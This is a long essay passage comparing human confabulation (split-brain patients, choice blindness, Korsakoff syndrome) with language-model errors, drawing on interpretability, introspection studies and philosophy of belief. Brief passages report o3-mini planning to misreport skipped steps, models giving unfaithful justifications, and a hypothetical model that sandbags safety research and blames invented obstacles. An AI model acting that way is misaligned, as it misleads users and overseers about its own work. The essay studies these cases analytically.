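Textbooks often add the stronger claim that a split brain contains two separate minds. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, calls the original evidence for this "mostly descriptive". He was reporting on *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), for which the Amsterdam psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients at length. Like earlier patients, they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report what had appeared on either side well above chance, and equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

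Gazzaniga's side replied in Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), *Unifying control over the body*. They pointed out that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, that rough information about location can cross between them through deeper parts of the brain, and that the hemispheres can learn to cue each other through small movements. One patient, L.B., could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one "stood out". Pinto's group had not reported reaction times for its spoken-answer experiments, so its patients may have used a similar trick. The two sides also disagree about the data. Volz and colleagues say a patient could report where a picture was across the divide between the hemispheres, but not what it was.

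*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by members of both camps, concludes that perception is largely split, that control of responses seems partly unified, and that the evidence cannot settle whether there are one or two minds. It also suggests that patients who said they saw nothing on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there.

New patients have since strengthened the classic picture. Bekir's group, which includes Gazzaniga, tested four people in Germany. In one task, they touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same place on either the same hand or the other one:

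| Patient | What remained of the corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Nothing | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Nothing | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Nothing | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm at the back | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Some of these numbers are very small, partly because the researchers stopped when a patient became frustrated. BT's result surprised them because they had expected the remaining fibres to carry only visual information. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study, supports BT's result. A few surviving fibres could therefore hide the effects of the surgery, but they could hardly produce P.S.'s failures.

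The two sides of the debate met again in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control in a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Edward de Haan, a co-author of the 2017 study, again argued against two independent agents. *Visual integration across fixation* supports his view with evidence from another patient, DDC, who seemed to combine information from both sides when the task forced him to proceed deliberately. Time since surgery may explain part of the conflict, because the German patients with complete cuts were between six months and three years past surgery, while Pinto's had had many years to learn to compensate.

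The interpreter hypothesis can hold whether split-brain patients have one mind or two, because it requires only that the information behind an action did not reach the process that produced the spoken explanation. In LeDoux and colleagues' study, P.S. could not name the words flashed to his right hemisphere, and a check like that on each trial matters more to the hypothesis than the number of minds. The number does affect how to judge his sincerity. If he had two minds, the one that spoke did not know about the snow scene, but if he had one, he was more like the patients who deny a paralysis that still slows their responses to sentences about disability.

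### Inventing reasons with an intact brain

Healthy people also give reasons that cannot be right. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, so position clearly made a difference. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have had any effect.

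Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from shared ideas about what usually causes a choice. An onlooker with the same ideas would guess the same reason, so people don't need private knowledge to give it. The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers who worked from left to right may have preferred each pair to the previous one unless it seemed worse. In that case, position itself was not their reason, and they were right to deny that it was.

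Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by secretly swapping what people had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials. The figure rose to no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included everyone who later said they had suspected something.

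Most of the participants who did not notice that their choice had been switched explained a choice they had not made. Johansson's group named this failure to notice "choice blindness". One man said he had made his choice because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Raters found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.

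This is stronger evidence than the split-brain anecdotes in one respect, because the researchers counted both detections and failures to detect. It shows that people can give a fluent, detailed reason for a choice they did not make. But it does not show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false. The man who mentioned the earrings might have given an accurate reason for his original choice if he had been holding the right photograph.

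### A model's account of its own arithmetic

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be false in much the same way. In the study that covered the Michael Batkin questions, Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

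The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Training rewarded any internal method that made the right sum more probable. The explanations in its training text came from people, who describe carrying the 1. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory better than it fits the split-brain cases, because a common idea of how addition works is enough to produce the explanation. Anthropic's method only partly reconstructs a network's computation, but the two routes it found were quite different from the method in the explanation.

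An older counterpart to the stockings experiment is a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

P.S. could not have given the right reason aloud, because the surgery had cut the pathway that would have carried information about the snow scene to the part of his brain that controlled speech. A language model has no such cut. While it produces an explanation, it can still draw on its earlier activity, including the activity behind the answer. The false account of addition therefore shows that the model did not use that information, but leaves open whether it ever could.

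### Planting a thought in a model

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study first released in 2025. He used a method called concept injection. Researchers record a network's activity on text that involves some concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtract its activity on similar text without it. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept. They then add this pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

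*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms when researchers had injected nothing. In the successful cases, the model mentioned an injected thought before it had produced any text that could have revealed the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. J.W., by contrast, may have worked out his answer by looking at where his hand was pointing.

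Success also depended on the strength of the injection. The model failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones produced garbled or confused answers. Even a correct answer could include invented details. In one example, the model described the injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be embellishments with no basis in the network's internal state.

Another experiment is closer to choice blindness. The researchers gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as its answer. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. They then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread into the network's activity from before the word appeared. This time the model tended to answer that it had meant the word, and it sometimes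 invented a reason for connecting the painting with bread. Injecting an unrelated concept had much less effect.

The text was identical in both versions, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. This resembles the comparator in theories of anosognosia, where a plan to move the arm leads patients to claim a movement that never happened. In Lindsey's experiment, a planted thought leads the model to claim a word it did not choose. "Bread" is a very strange response to a crooked painting, whereas both faces had been reasonable choices, so one shouldn't conclude that models detect switches better than Johansson's participants did.

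### Replications and simpler explanations

Other groups have reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open models. Godet, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found better-than-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer, so the results can't be explained entirely by injections making models more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

More seriously, the model may detect only that something is unusual. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald investigated whether an injection makes the ordinary text of the conversation look improbable, which would let a model infer that something was wrong without access to the injected thought. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models which pass the detection test cannot reliably distinguish an injection from a comparable change to the input text. Detecting that something is unusual would still be useful, but it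 is much less than knowing one's own reasons. The experiment with "bread" may have a similar explanation, since planting the concept might just make the word seem less out of place.

*Latent Introspection* also contains the closest parallel to the split brain. Researchers injected concepts into Qwen-32B, an open model, and examined both its answers and the scores it gave to possible answers. The injections shifted the scores, but the model usually answered that there had been none. The signal was strongest in earlier layers and faded towards the last one. Two other models showed the same fading. P.S.'s brain likewise contained information about the snow that never reached his speech. In the models, though, the connection is weak rather than cut, and training can strengthen it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training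 raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, again without false alarms. On concepts absent from the training, the model named the right one 71.2 per cent of the time.

That is a large improvement, but it concerns a signal that researchers injected. It doesn't show that the same model would describe its method of addition correctly. An injected concept is a single strong pattern with a name, whereas the routes the model uses to add 36 and 59 involve many small steps that ordinary language has no words for.

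### False reasons and false facts

Split-brain patients mostly invent explanations when they have to account for something they have visibly done, such as pointing at a shovel, which is hard to deny. When Gazzaniga's patients were asked what picture they had seen on the left, they said they had seen nothing rather than making one up. Similarly, when researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted she felt nothing, though she could correctly locate a touch on that hand.

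Language models invent explanations of their own behaviour as well as facts about the world. DeepSeek-V3 gave false dates for Adam Kalai's birthday because it had no reliable date to give. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it had carried the 1 had a different cause, since it had just computed the sum correctly and still misdescribed its method.

Some statements belong to both groups. J.W. mentioned the bell to explain his choice, but he was also making a claim about the morning's events, which a witness could have checked. A model that falsely says it ran code is making a claim about itself that can be checked against the software's records. Reasons are usually harder to check, because exposing an invented one requires an experiment that controls the real cause, such as a flashed picture, a switched photograph or an injected concept.

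An explanation of why an action works is different again, because it is about the world. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions a machine can run. The models' choices succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When the task was to tune the training of another program, the explanations were right more often than the choices succeeded, by 30 points. The study compares only two tasks, and the confidence interval for the 61-point difference between them runs from 33 to 91. A model that explains a compiler wrongly may still be right about its own reasons, because it might have chosen the setting for the mistaken reason it gave.

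One line of split-brain research does concern false facts. *Right-Hemisphere Memory Superiority* describes six memory experiments with a split-brain patient. The right hemisphere was better than the left at rejecting new items that resembled studied ones, including faces, abstract shapes and words from the same category. Mistaking a similar item for a studied one is closer to a model naming the wrong paper by a familiar researcher than anything P.S. said about the shovel, but the evidence comes from one patient.

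### A left hemisphere without a right

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation*, suggest that a language model resembles a left hemisphere that has lost the moderating influence of the right and so confidently produces false information. They propose that human oversight could supply that influence. They start from the observation that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere. They rely on a book by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist for their description of what each hemisphere does, and they do not discuss split-brain patients.

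Split-brain patients provide a fairly direct test of whether missing input is enough to make a speaker invent facts as a chatbot does, because their left hemisphere speaks without the usual input from the right. These patients do not invent birthdays or books in ordinary conversation. According to Corballis, their verbal intelligence stays intact and the left hemisphere solves problems as well as before. They give false accounts mainly of actions that the right hemisphere started, and a language model has no second hemisphere that could start actions.

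The link with right-sided damage also varies by condition, holding fairly well for denial of paralysis but poorly for amnesia. Korsakoff syndrome, which Smith and colleagues include in their own list of causes, is not a disease of the right hemisphere, and Schnider traces the confabulations that patients act on to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on both sides of the brain.

Specialists also disagree with how Smith and colleagues describe the hemispheres. Smith and colleagues call the left hemisphere on its own literal and simplistic. Gazzaniga calls the right hemisphere literal and truthful and the left one inventive, which would suit Smith and colleagues' comparison better. Corballis proposes a second interpreter, for vision, in the right hemisphere, which complicates both accounts. A two-dimensional image on the retina could come from countless three-dimensional scenes, and the right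 hemisphere is better at some of the inferences that determine which one we see. For example, it can perceive a partly hidden square that the left hemisphere misses. So the right hemisphere also goes beyond the evidence, at least in vision.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* provides the best case for the comparison. It associates the left hemisphere with reducing uncertainty by creating explanations, and the right with resolving inconsistencies. A system that was good at creating explanations but poor at resolving inconsistencies would resemble a model that defends a false answer. But many language models can find inconsistencies when developers have them compare their own answers, and they do so with the same network that produced the errors, without adding anything that corresponds to a right hemisphere.

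Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" partly because they think it does not imply consciousness. Their comparison undermines this advantage, since the speaking left hemisphere is the part of a split-brain patient whose consciousness researchers doubt least. Their advice that a person should check what a model produces in medicine is sensible without the neuroanatomy, because a doctor can check a drug dose against the patient's chart and the pharmacy's reference book.

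## Whether unfounded but non-deceptive assertion is a real category

CA blamed her illness on a sore throat, P.S. said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. None of these answers was well founded, and none shows any sign of an intention to deceive. But the absence of deceit is a weak basis for a category, because jokes, novels and ordinary mistakes aren't deceitful either. Whether these cases belong together depends on what else the definition requires, especially whether the speaker must believe the answer.

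### Lies, mistakes, guesses and bullshit

On the traditional definition, people lie when they state something they believe to be false and want the listener to believe it. Someone who passes on a train time from an out-of-date timetable has made an honest mistake, since they believe it and have a fairly good reason to. Someone who guesses knows they have no good reason for their answer. If the listener also knows it is a guess, as in a multiple-choice exam, it misleads nobody. A person who presents the guess as knowledge is bluffing.

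In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. For example, a candidate might tell every town on the campaign trail that it has the friendliest people in the country. One of those claims may be true, but the candidate doesn't have to keep track of the truth, as a liar does in order to hide it. Frankfurt thought such speakers do hide the fact that they aren't trying to describe the world accurately. He wrote of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

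Confabulating patients seem to be trying to get the facts right, so they aren't bullshitting. It is harder to say how they differ from people who make honest mistakes. *Stranger than Fiction* uses imaginary participants in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, who all say they chose the right-hand pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings, which are identical, but right about why she chose them, so she has made an honest mistake. Roberto is confabulating, because he chose the pair for its position and came up with the brightness when asked why. A listener couldn't tell the two apart, because they use the same words.

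### Hirstein's six conditions

The philosopher William Hirstein proposed an influential definition of confabulation in *Brain Fiction* (2005). Doctors had traditionally defined confabulations as false reports of memories, and in *Introduction* (2009) Hirstein disputes each part of that definition. Suppose a Korsakoff patient gives the wrong weekday four times and then correctly says it is Tuesday. The fifth answer has no better basis than the others, so a confabulation need not be false. It need not be a verbal report either, since researchers have used the word for drawings in which patients added details that were not in the original. And many confabulations aren't based on memories. A broader definition, "a false claim without intent to deceive", would cover sarcasm, storytelling and every honest mistake.

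According to Hirstein's own definition, a person confabulates that p (where p is any statement) if and only if the person:

1. claims that p;
2. believes that p;
3. has poor grounds for thinking that p;
4. does not know that the grounds are poor;
5. should know that they are poor;
6. is confident that p.

One of Hirstein's examples is a man, retired for 20 years, who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. In Hirstein's account, damage to memory or perception produces such a patient's bad answer (condition 3), and damage to the brain's checking processes lets it through (condition 4). Many patients with damage only to the hippocampus or nearby areas freely admit that they can't remember, because their checking still works. Condition 5 adds that a properly working brain would have rejected the answer.

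Strategic retrieval theory and the two-factor theory of anosognosia have the same two-part structure, which Hirstein extends to every kind of confabulation. *Confabulation and delusion* (2009), which reviews his book, doubts that any single checking mechanism could unify such different symptoms. Hirstein doesn't need a single mechanism, because he suggests that the brain may have several checks, each for its own kind of information. This would explain why someone can deny a paralysis and be sensible about everything else. But the different confabulations would then share a pattern rather than a particular mechanism.

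Bortolotti and Cox, in *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009), object that a person could meet all the conditions of such a definition without confabulating. For example, a devoted reader of horoscopes might announce that she will receive money on Thursday. She believes this and feels sure of it, but her grounds are poor, and she doesn't realise that they are, although she should. She meets all six conditions, but few people would call her prediction a confabulation. They also complain that these definitions mention only what is bad about confabulation, when it may also help people preserve a sense of who they are. That may well be true, but it doesn't help decide which statements are confabulations.

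### Competing definitions

Max Coltheart and Martha Turner's 2009 definition of confabulation, quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, doesn't require belief. In their view, people confabulate if they don't know or can't access the answer to a question, give an answer instead of saying "I don't know", and don't intend to deceive the questioner. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays fit this description without any assumptions about machine minds. But so does a random guess in an exam, which isn't meant to deceive because the examiner knows that candidates guess. Talland had good reason to exclude random guesses in 1961. The definition also covers only answers to questions, so it leaves out false memories that patients offer unasked.

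In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) defines confabulation by its causes. A real memory depends on an earlier experience, so if the person had experienced something different, they would remember something different. A confabulation lacks this connection. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who, on hardly any evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did once have it, undetected. The apparent memory is accurate, but it is still a confabulation because the cancer played no part in producing it.

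Bernecker's theory is about human memory, but a test like his would also work on a language model. Researchers could train a small model twice, changing one person's birthday in the training text the second time. If the model's answer changed to match, the answer depended on the text. An invented birthday would fail this test whether or not the model believed it. But because a model has no past experiences to remember, the test would show only whether its answer has a source.

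In *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, Murray and Finocchiaro reject the idea that confabulation is a malfunction. They start with healthy people, such as couples who exaggerate each other's good qualities, and describe confabulation as a kind of wilful ignorance that makes people more predictable and relationships more resilient. On this view, the amnesic patients for whom doctors introduced the word become the unusual cases. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, which has no relationship to protect.

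### Does the model believe its answer?

DeepSeek-V3 clearly meets Hirstein's third condition, that the grounds for a claim be poor, since it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in response to the same request. It also made a claim in Hirstein's broad sense, which includes pointing and drawing. Some philosophers would object that a claim requires an intention to communicate. If they are right, the model only produced a sentence that readers take for a claim.

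Whether language models have beliefs is more disputed. On one view they have none, because they are built to produce likely text and nothing in them has the function of representing the world. If so, no model can confabulate in Hirstein's sense, but no model can lie or make an honest mistake either. This view therefore doesn't distinguish an invented date from an error that the model learned from a book.

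On a second view, belief requires only stable dispositions, whatever inner workings produce them. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will say so if asked, hurry at a quarter to, and be surprised to find it open at seven. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related idea, that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 did not believe that Kalai was born on 3 July, because on the next attempt it gave 15 June. If a model gave the same wrong date however the user phrased the question, and used it to work out Kalai's age and star sign, there would be a much stronger case that it believed the date. Human patients don't always pass this test either. Schnider's group could not tell from her behaviour whether the woman who placed her hospital in another city believed her own story.

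A third view requires a state inside the network that both represents the fact and guides the answer. The Polish models, for instance, contained an almost perfect signal for familiar names, but it hardly affected whether they abstained. For Kalai's birthday, the network probably represented what a birthday looks like but had no reliable information about his.

An invented date that changes with every attempt therefore probably fails the belief condition on all three views, while one that stays the same passes on the second view and might pass on the third. This matters for the choice between the two technical definitions of confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues' definition covers arbitrary errors, which a model is least likely to believe, so in this respect it picks out the errors least like the clinical condition.

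### Confidence, and what a model should know

Hirstein's patients are serenely certain. DeepSeek-V3's answers had the form of certainty, since a bare date contains no "perhaps", but its probabilities were almost certainly less decided. Suppose it had given one date a probability of 0.9, and the software had picked dates in proportion to their probabilities. At least two of three answers would then have been that date with a probability of

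3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

All three were different, so the model almost certainly failed condition 6 if confidence means probability, though it met the condition if confidence means tone. A user who asked only once would have noticed only the tone.

Condition 4 requires that the speaker not know its grounds are poor. A stopped clock meets this condition trivially because it knows nothing, and so does a language model if it knows nothing. The condition is therefore informative only for a speaker that could have known its grounds were poor.

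As Murray and Finocchiaro point out, Hirstein uses "should" in condition 5 in the sense in which a car in good working order should move down the road. On another possible reading, people should know only what they are able to know. Bortolotti's blog post *Confabulatory explanations* applies this reading to people who choose between identical pairs of socks. They should notice that no pair is softer than the others, but their ignorance of the real cause is "faultless" because introspection can't reveal that a sock's position influenced them. Applied strictly, this reading would mean that patients whose brain damage had destroyed the ability to check did not meet condition 5, which would exclude some of the clearest cases of confabulation. Hirstein's reading includes them because its standard is what a person could know if their brain were working properly.

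What counts as working properly is much less clear for a language model. If its training rewarded guessing, an invented date is a sign that the training worked. The invention is a failure only by another standard, such as the developer's promise of accurate answers or the user's request for a date only if the model knows it.

These last two standards are the sensible ones for a product, but they turn condition 5 into a statement about what the developer owes the user. If a company sells a model as a source of facts and leaves out an available check, its staff should have known better. Hirstein's definition requires something in the patient to be broken, and the company's failure doesn't show that anything in the model is.

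### The case for "bullshit"

The usual argument for the word "confabulation", which De Boer and colleagues make, is that language models produce plausible fabrications without intending to deceive anyone. But Frankfurt's bullshitter may also have no wish to deceive anyone about the facts, and some philosophers think "bullshit" fits better.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the term "bullshit" fits ChatGPT's output whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth. They call speech produced with this indifference "soft bullshit" if the speaker doesn't intend to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and "hard bullshit" if the speaker does. They suggest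 more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to seem like an ordinary partner in conversation.

Their main objection to "confabulation" is that the word implies something exceptional happens when an answer is false, though the model predicts the next token the same way whether the answer is true or false. This is correct at a general level, but the internal processing can differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for known answers when it named Michael Jordan's sport, but those features became active for Michael Batkin only when researchers intervened. The same objection would also apply to patients. An amnesic patient's true and false memories come from the same damaged system, as the example of Tuesday shows, and doctors still find the word useful.

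The first half of the argument, about a system without intentions, has a different problem, which is that a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either, and nobody would call it indifferent. Hicks and colleagues reply that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like claims. That is fair, but it replaces Frankfurt's criterion, the speaker's attitude, with the appearance of the text. Some philosophers have accepted giving up the attitude and use a procedure instead, counting a machine as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. On that definition, a model could stop bullshitting as soon as its developers added a suitable check, so whether "ChatGPT is bullshit" is true would depend on the version.

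The second half of the argument rests on what designers build models to do, and it describes pretraining better than later training. Developers now also train models to give accurate answers and sometimes to abstain. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, hardly ever guesses when it lacks the right answer. A speaker with no concern for the truth would have no reason to abstain so often. The model itself may care about nothing and merely have a habit its developers trained into it, but in that case any indifference belongs to developers who tolerate guessing when they could reduce it.

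In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) considers the earlier replies to Hicks and colleagues incomplete and argues that Hicks and colleagues' position has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also objects on practical grounds that calling the output bullshit in education conflicts with current advice on good teaching and undermines attempts to reduce the harm these tools do. This is a reason for teachers to be careful with the word, but the word could still be accurate.

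### Rejecting all the mental words

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They treat each term as a metaphor. A metaphor should help people understand something unfamiliar by comparing it with something they understand better. It can fail because the two things are too different, because their parts can't be matched in a workable way, or because the familiar thing is itself unclear.

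They think "confabulation" fails partly because researchers don't agree on what it means. Narrowing it to false memories doesn't help, in their view, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that human confabulation helps speakers make sense of events that matter to them, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

The complaint about unclear meaning is justified, and NIST's definition, which leaves out belief and memory, is a good example of the result. The complaint that people and chatbots are categorically different would also rule out useful metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry accept that comparing minds with machines can be helpful, as when someone who is out of practice says "I'm a little rusty today", although minds don't rust. A difference spoils a metaphor only if it affects the point of the comparison. A chatbot's lack of a personal past hardly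 matters if the point is that a fluent answer may be unfounded, but it matters a great deal if the point is how the error arises or how to treat it.

### Role play and delusion

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, one can say the character believes Kalai was born on 3 July without attributing the belief to the network. They distinguish a chatbot that makes something up from one that repeats in good faith an error it learned in training, and from one that plays a deceitful character.

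Treating the model as playing a character makes it easy to keep everyday words like "believes" without taking a position on machine minds. But it makes sincerity a property of the character, and an actor playing an honest man may still be lying about his own age. The view also doesn't explain why a model invents a date. A well-played helpful expert would admit to not knowing a stranger's birthday, so the explanation has to come from the training that shaped the character.

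*On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (Harnad, 2025) is a published conversation between the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and Anthropic's Claude. Harnad thinks that "confabulation" is the right word for some of the models' errors, but that they have nothing to do with the memory errors seen in neurology. He prefers to compare them to the Capgras and Cotard syndromes. Patients with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and patients with Cotard syndrome may believe that they are dead.

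On a popular theory that Hirstein describes, a Capgras patient has lost the feeling of warmth or familiarity that normally comes with seeing a loved one. The patient's father looks right but feels like a stranger, and the patient explains this by believing he is an impostor. DeepSeek-V3 had no strange experience to explain when it produced a birthday. The comparison works better for a model's false account of its own behaviour, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, although that model was explaining an ordinary sum rather than a strange experience.

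Delusions are also harder to correct than most chatbot errors. Bernecker lists resistance to counterevidence as one of the differences between delusions and confabulations. Harnad himself observes that training has made Claude admit errors at once and apologise profusely, whereas patients may become defensive or even violent. He thinks this is because patients feel the conflict when someone contradicts them, while a language model, in his view, feels nothing. If so, the comparison with delusion fails on one of the features that distinguish delusions from confabulations.

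### Signs of doubt inside the network

Researchers can often read a model's uncertainty from its internal activity, even when its answer sounds sure. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, mention earlier work that treated confabulation as this mismatch between the confidence of a model's output and a measure of truthfulness inside the network. In a person, such a mismatch would suggest that the speaker did not quite believe the answer, but confabulation in the clinical sense requires that the speaker believe it.

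Some patients who deny a paralysis react more slowly to sentences about disability, but few clinicians would call them liars for that. Bortolotti notes that philosophers debate whether patients who realise the truth at some level are partly to blame for their false explanations. If a slow reaction does not make a patient insincere, then a signal that researchers can detect in a network, but that plays no part in the answer, does not make the model insincere either.

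Sometimes the signal does affect the answer. The models that Kim and colleagues tested expressed uncertainty about most of their persistent errors when invited to. Some of Marcel's patients similarly gave more accurate answers when the examiner changed the wording. In both cases, different questions probably draw on different information, which is a more likely explanation than bluffing.

Evidence of insincerity would be stronger if it showed that the model's doubt helped to shape a misleading answer. One example is the summary of o3-mini's reasoning, in which the model noted that it had skipped steps and planned to tell the user otherwise. An unhedged answer from a model that has doubts is not enough to show insincerity. Such an answer misrepresents how sure the model is, and a person who gave it knowingly would be bluffing, but whether a network can do so knowingly depends again on which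 view of belief is right.

### Five cases

The table applies these distinctions to five cases. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on one's view of belief in machines.

| Case | Believes it? | Good grounds? | Aware that grounds are poor? | Aims to mislead? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Korsakoff patient, long retired, describes yesterday at work | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | No | No | No | Confabulation |
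| A student guesses in an exam | No | No | Yes | No, if the examiner expects guesses | Guess |
| A model invents a birth date | Probably not, if the date keeps changing | No | Disputed | No sign of it | Confabulation only if belief is unnecessary |
| A model repeats a common myth | Disputed, but its answer is stable | Some, from many texts | Disputed | No | Honest mistake, or the nearest thing to one |
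| A model hides deliberately poor work | Disputed | Not the main issue | Disputed | Apparently | Deception |

De Boer and colleagues say that a model which repeats an error from its training text is misinformed, not confabulating. A causal test like Bernecker's gives the same result, because the model would have answered differently if the texts had been different. However, the training text for a myth such as "people use only 10 per cent of their brains" also contains many corrections, so a model might answer a neutral question correctly but repeat the myth to a user who takes it for granted. De Boer and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why vaccines cause autism. If the model supplies an explanation although it would deny the claim in another conversation, it is going along with the user, and calling its answer an honest mistake is too generous.

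The last case is a hypothetical model that does worse work on AI safety research than on equally difficult research into making AI more capable. It does not disclose this, and it blames the poor results on obstacles it invented.

Taken alone, an invented obstacle could pass for a confabulation, like that of a patient with a paralysed arm who blames arthritis. The comparison across equally difficult tasks makes this innocent explanation unlikely, because a general tendency to imagine obstacles should affect both kinds of research about equally. The claim that the model invented the obstacle deliberately would still be an inference, though a reasonable one. Much of the deception would also need no false statement, since poor work can look like an honest attempt, and no category of assertions would cover that part.

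### Without the belief condition

If confabulation requires belief, the retired office worker is confabulating and DeepSeek-V3, with its changing birthdays, probably isn't. Without that requirement, the birthdays count as confabulation, but so does the student's guess. A definition that requires only poor grounds and no deceit covers every statement that is neither a lie nor well founded, and those statements aren't all one kind of thing.

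One could add a requirement about presentation and define confabulation as an ill-grounded answer that the speaker presents in the same way as its well-grounded ones, without meaning to mislead. This excludes jokes, fiction, and the student's guess as long as the examiner expects guessing. It includes CA, P.S. and the invented birthdays. It also includes the reader of horoscopes, so the definition is broader than any clinician would want. But it has positive content, and it doesn't depend on settling what a language model believes.

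The category of unfounded but non-deceptive assertion is useful mainly to listeners. If an answer belongs to it, the speaker's fluency and apparent honesty are no evidence that it is true, so the listener should check it against another source. This applies to a nurse listening to a patient who confabulates and to a lawyer reading a chatbot's list of cases.

Scientists usually expect a category to support further inferences. Someone who learns that an animal is a mammal can infer a good deal about its body. Learning that an answer is a confabulation in this broad sense reveals very little about its cause, how long it will last or what would correct it. For example, training helped the patients in Granada give more correct answers, but inviting language models to abstain did not do the same for them. Murray and Finocchiaro warn that grouping loosely related symptoms under one name would make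 patients harder to diagnose and treat, and developers have the same problem when they choose remedies for a model.

Some narrower categories support better predictions about their members. Patients who act on their false memories tend to have damage in the same part of the brain, make the same kind of error and follow a similar course of recovery. In language models, comparing several answers helps with errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not with errors that stay the same. However, knowing which group a patient belongs to doesn't help predict what a model will do.
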